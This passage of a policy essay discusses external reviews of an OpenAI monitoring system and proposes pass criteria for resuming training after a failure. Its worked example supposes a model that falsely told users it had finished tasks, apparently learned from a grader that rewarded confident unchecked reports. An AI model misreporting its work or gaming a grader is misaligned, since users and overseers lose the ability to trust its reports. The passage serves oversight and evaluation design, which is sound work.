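OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, the reviewers did not intend the pilot to give full public transparency. The review helped OpenAI learn about flaws it could fix, but it gave outsiders much less help in judging whether training was safe to resume.

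Checking a repair should take less work than finding the original flaw, because the reviewers already know where to look. METR and Redwood could return to retest the known flaws and look for similar ones. The assessments that OpenAI announced in November offer more time and, in some cases, access to training checkpoints. According to thezvi, the company describes this work as "complementing our safety cases". The published terms do not appear to let any assessor block training from restarting.

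### Usable criteria for one behaviour failure

Suppose the checkpoint in the example run failed because it falsely told users it had finished a task in 2.5% of trials, against a limit of 1%. The team suspects a grader that rewarded confident reports without checking them. Before testing a repair, the developer could commit to four conditions:

1. **Cause:** The team repeats the stretch of training in which the behaviour appeared, starting from the last clean checkpoint. The false reports return in all four reruns with the old grader and in none of four with the corrected one.
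2. **Held-out tests:** The repaired model makes a false report in at most three of 1,600 trials, each on a different task. The failed checkpoint takes the same test and clearly fails.
3. **Further training:** The model passes a fresh test of the same size after two more days of training.
4. **Signature:** A named executive who does not run the training signs the decision and explains any departure from the other conditions.

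The reruns show whether the grader matters. If the grader made no difference and four of the eight reruns went wrong by chance, the probability that those were the four with the old grader would be 1 in 70. With three reruns of each kind, it would be 1 in 20. The eight reruns would cost $24 million on the full cluster, so a developer might first try them on a smaller model, though the result might not apply to the larger one.

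A model that passes the held-out test probably has a true rate of false reports below 0.5%, half the rate that triggers a pause. A repaired model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass about 92% of the time. A rule of no false reports in 600 trials sets almost the same limit but would reject that model about 45% of the time. The held-out test is larger, but it costs only about $32,000 in computing.

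The developer also runs the test on the failed checkpoint to check that the test can detect the fault. At the checkpoint's measured rate, it should make about 40 false reports. If it makes only two or three, the test doesn't detect the fault, and the repaired model's pass is weak evidence that the repair worked. The tasks should include long ones that use tools and ones with a visible grader.

The developer can't meet the third condition while the run is stopped, so the executive should sign twice, once for a two-day trial and once for the rest of the run. In the example, the behaviour first appeared within half a day of training, so two days gives it four times as long to return. During the trial, the model stays in its sandbox and staff cannot use it for their work. The trial costs $12 million in computing, but if the model passes, the developer keeps the training.

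The signed record should also list the grounds for withdrawing the approval, such as a rate above 0.5% in a later test or the discovery of another grader with the same flaw. If the repaired model makes five false reports and the executive approves it anyway, the record should include the number, the reason for the approval and the executive's name.
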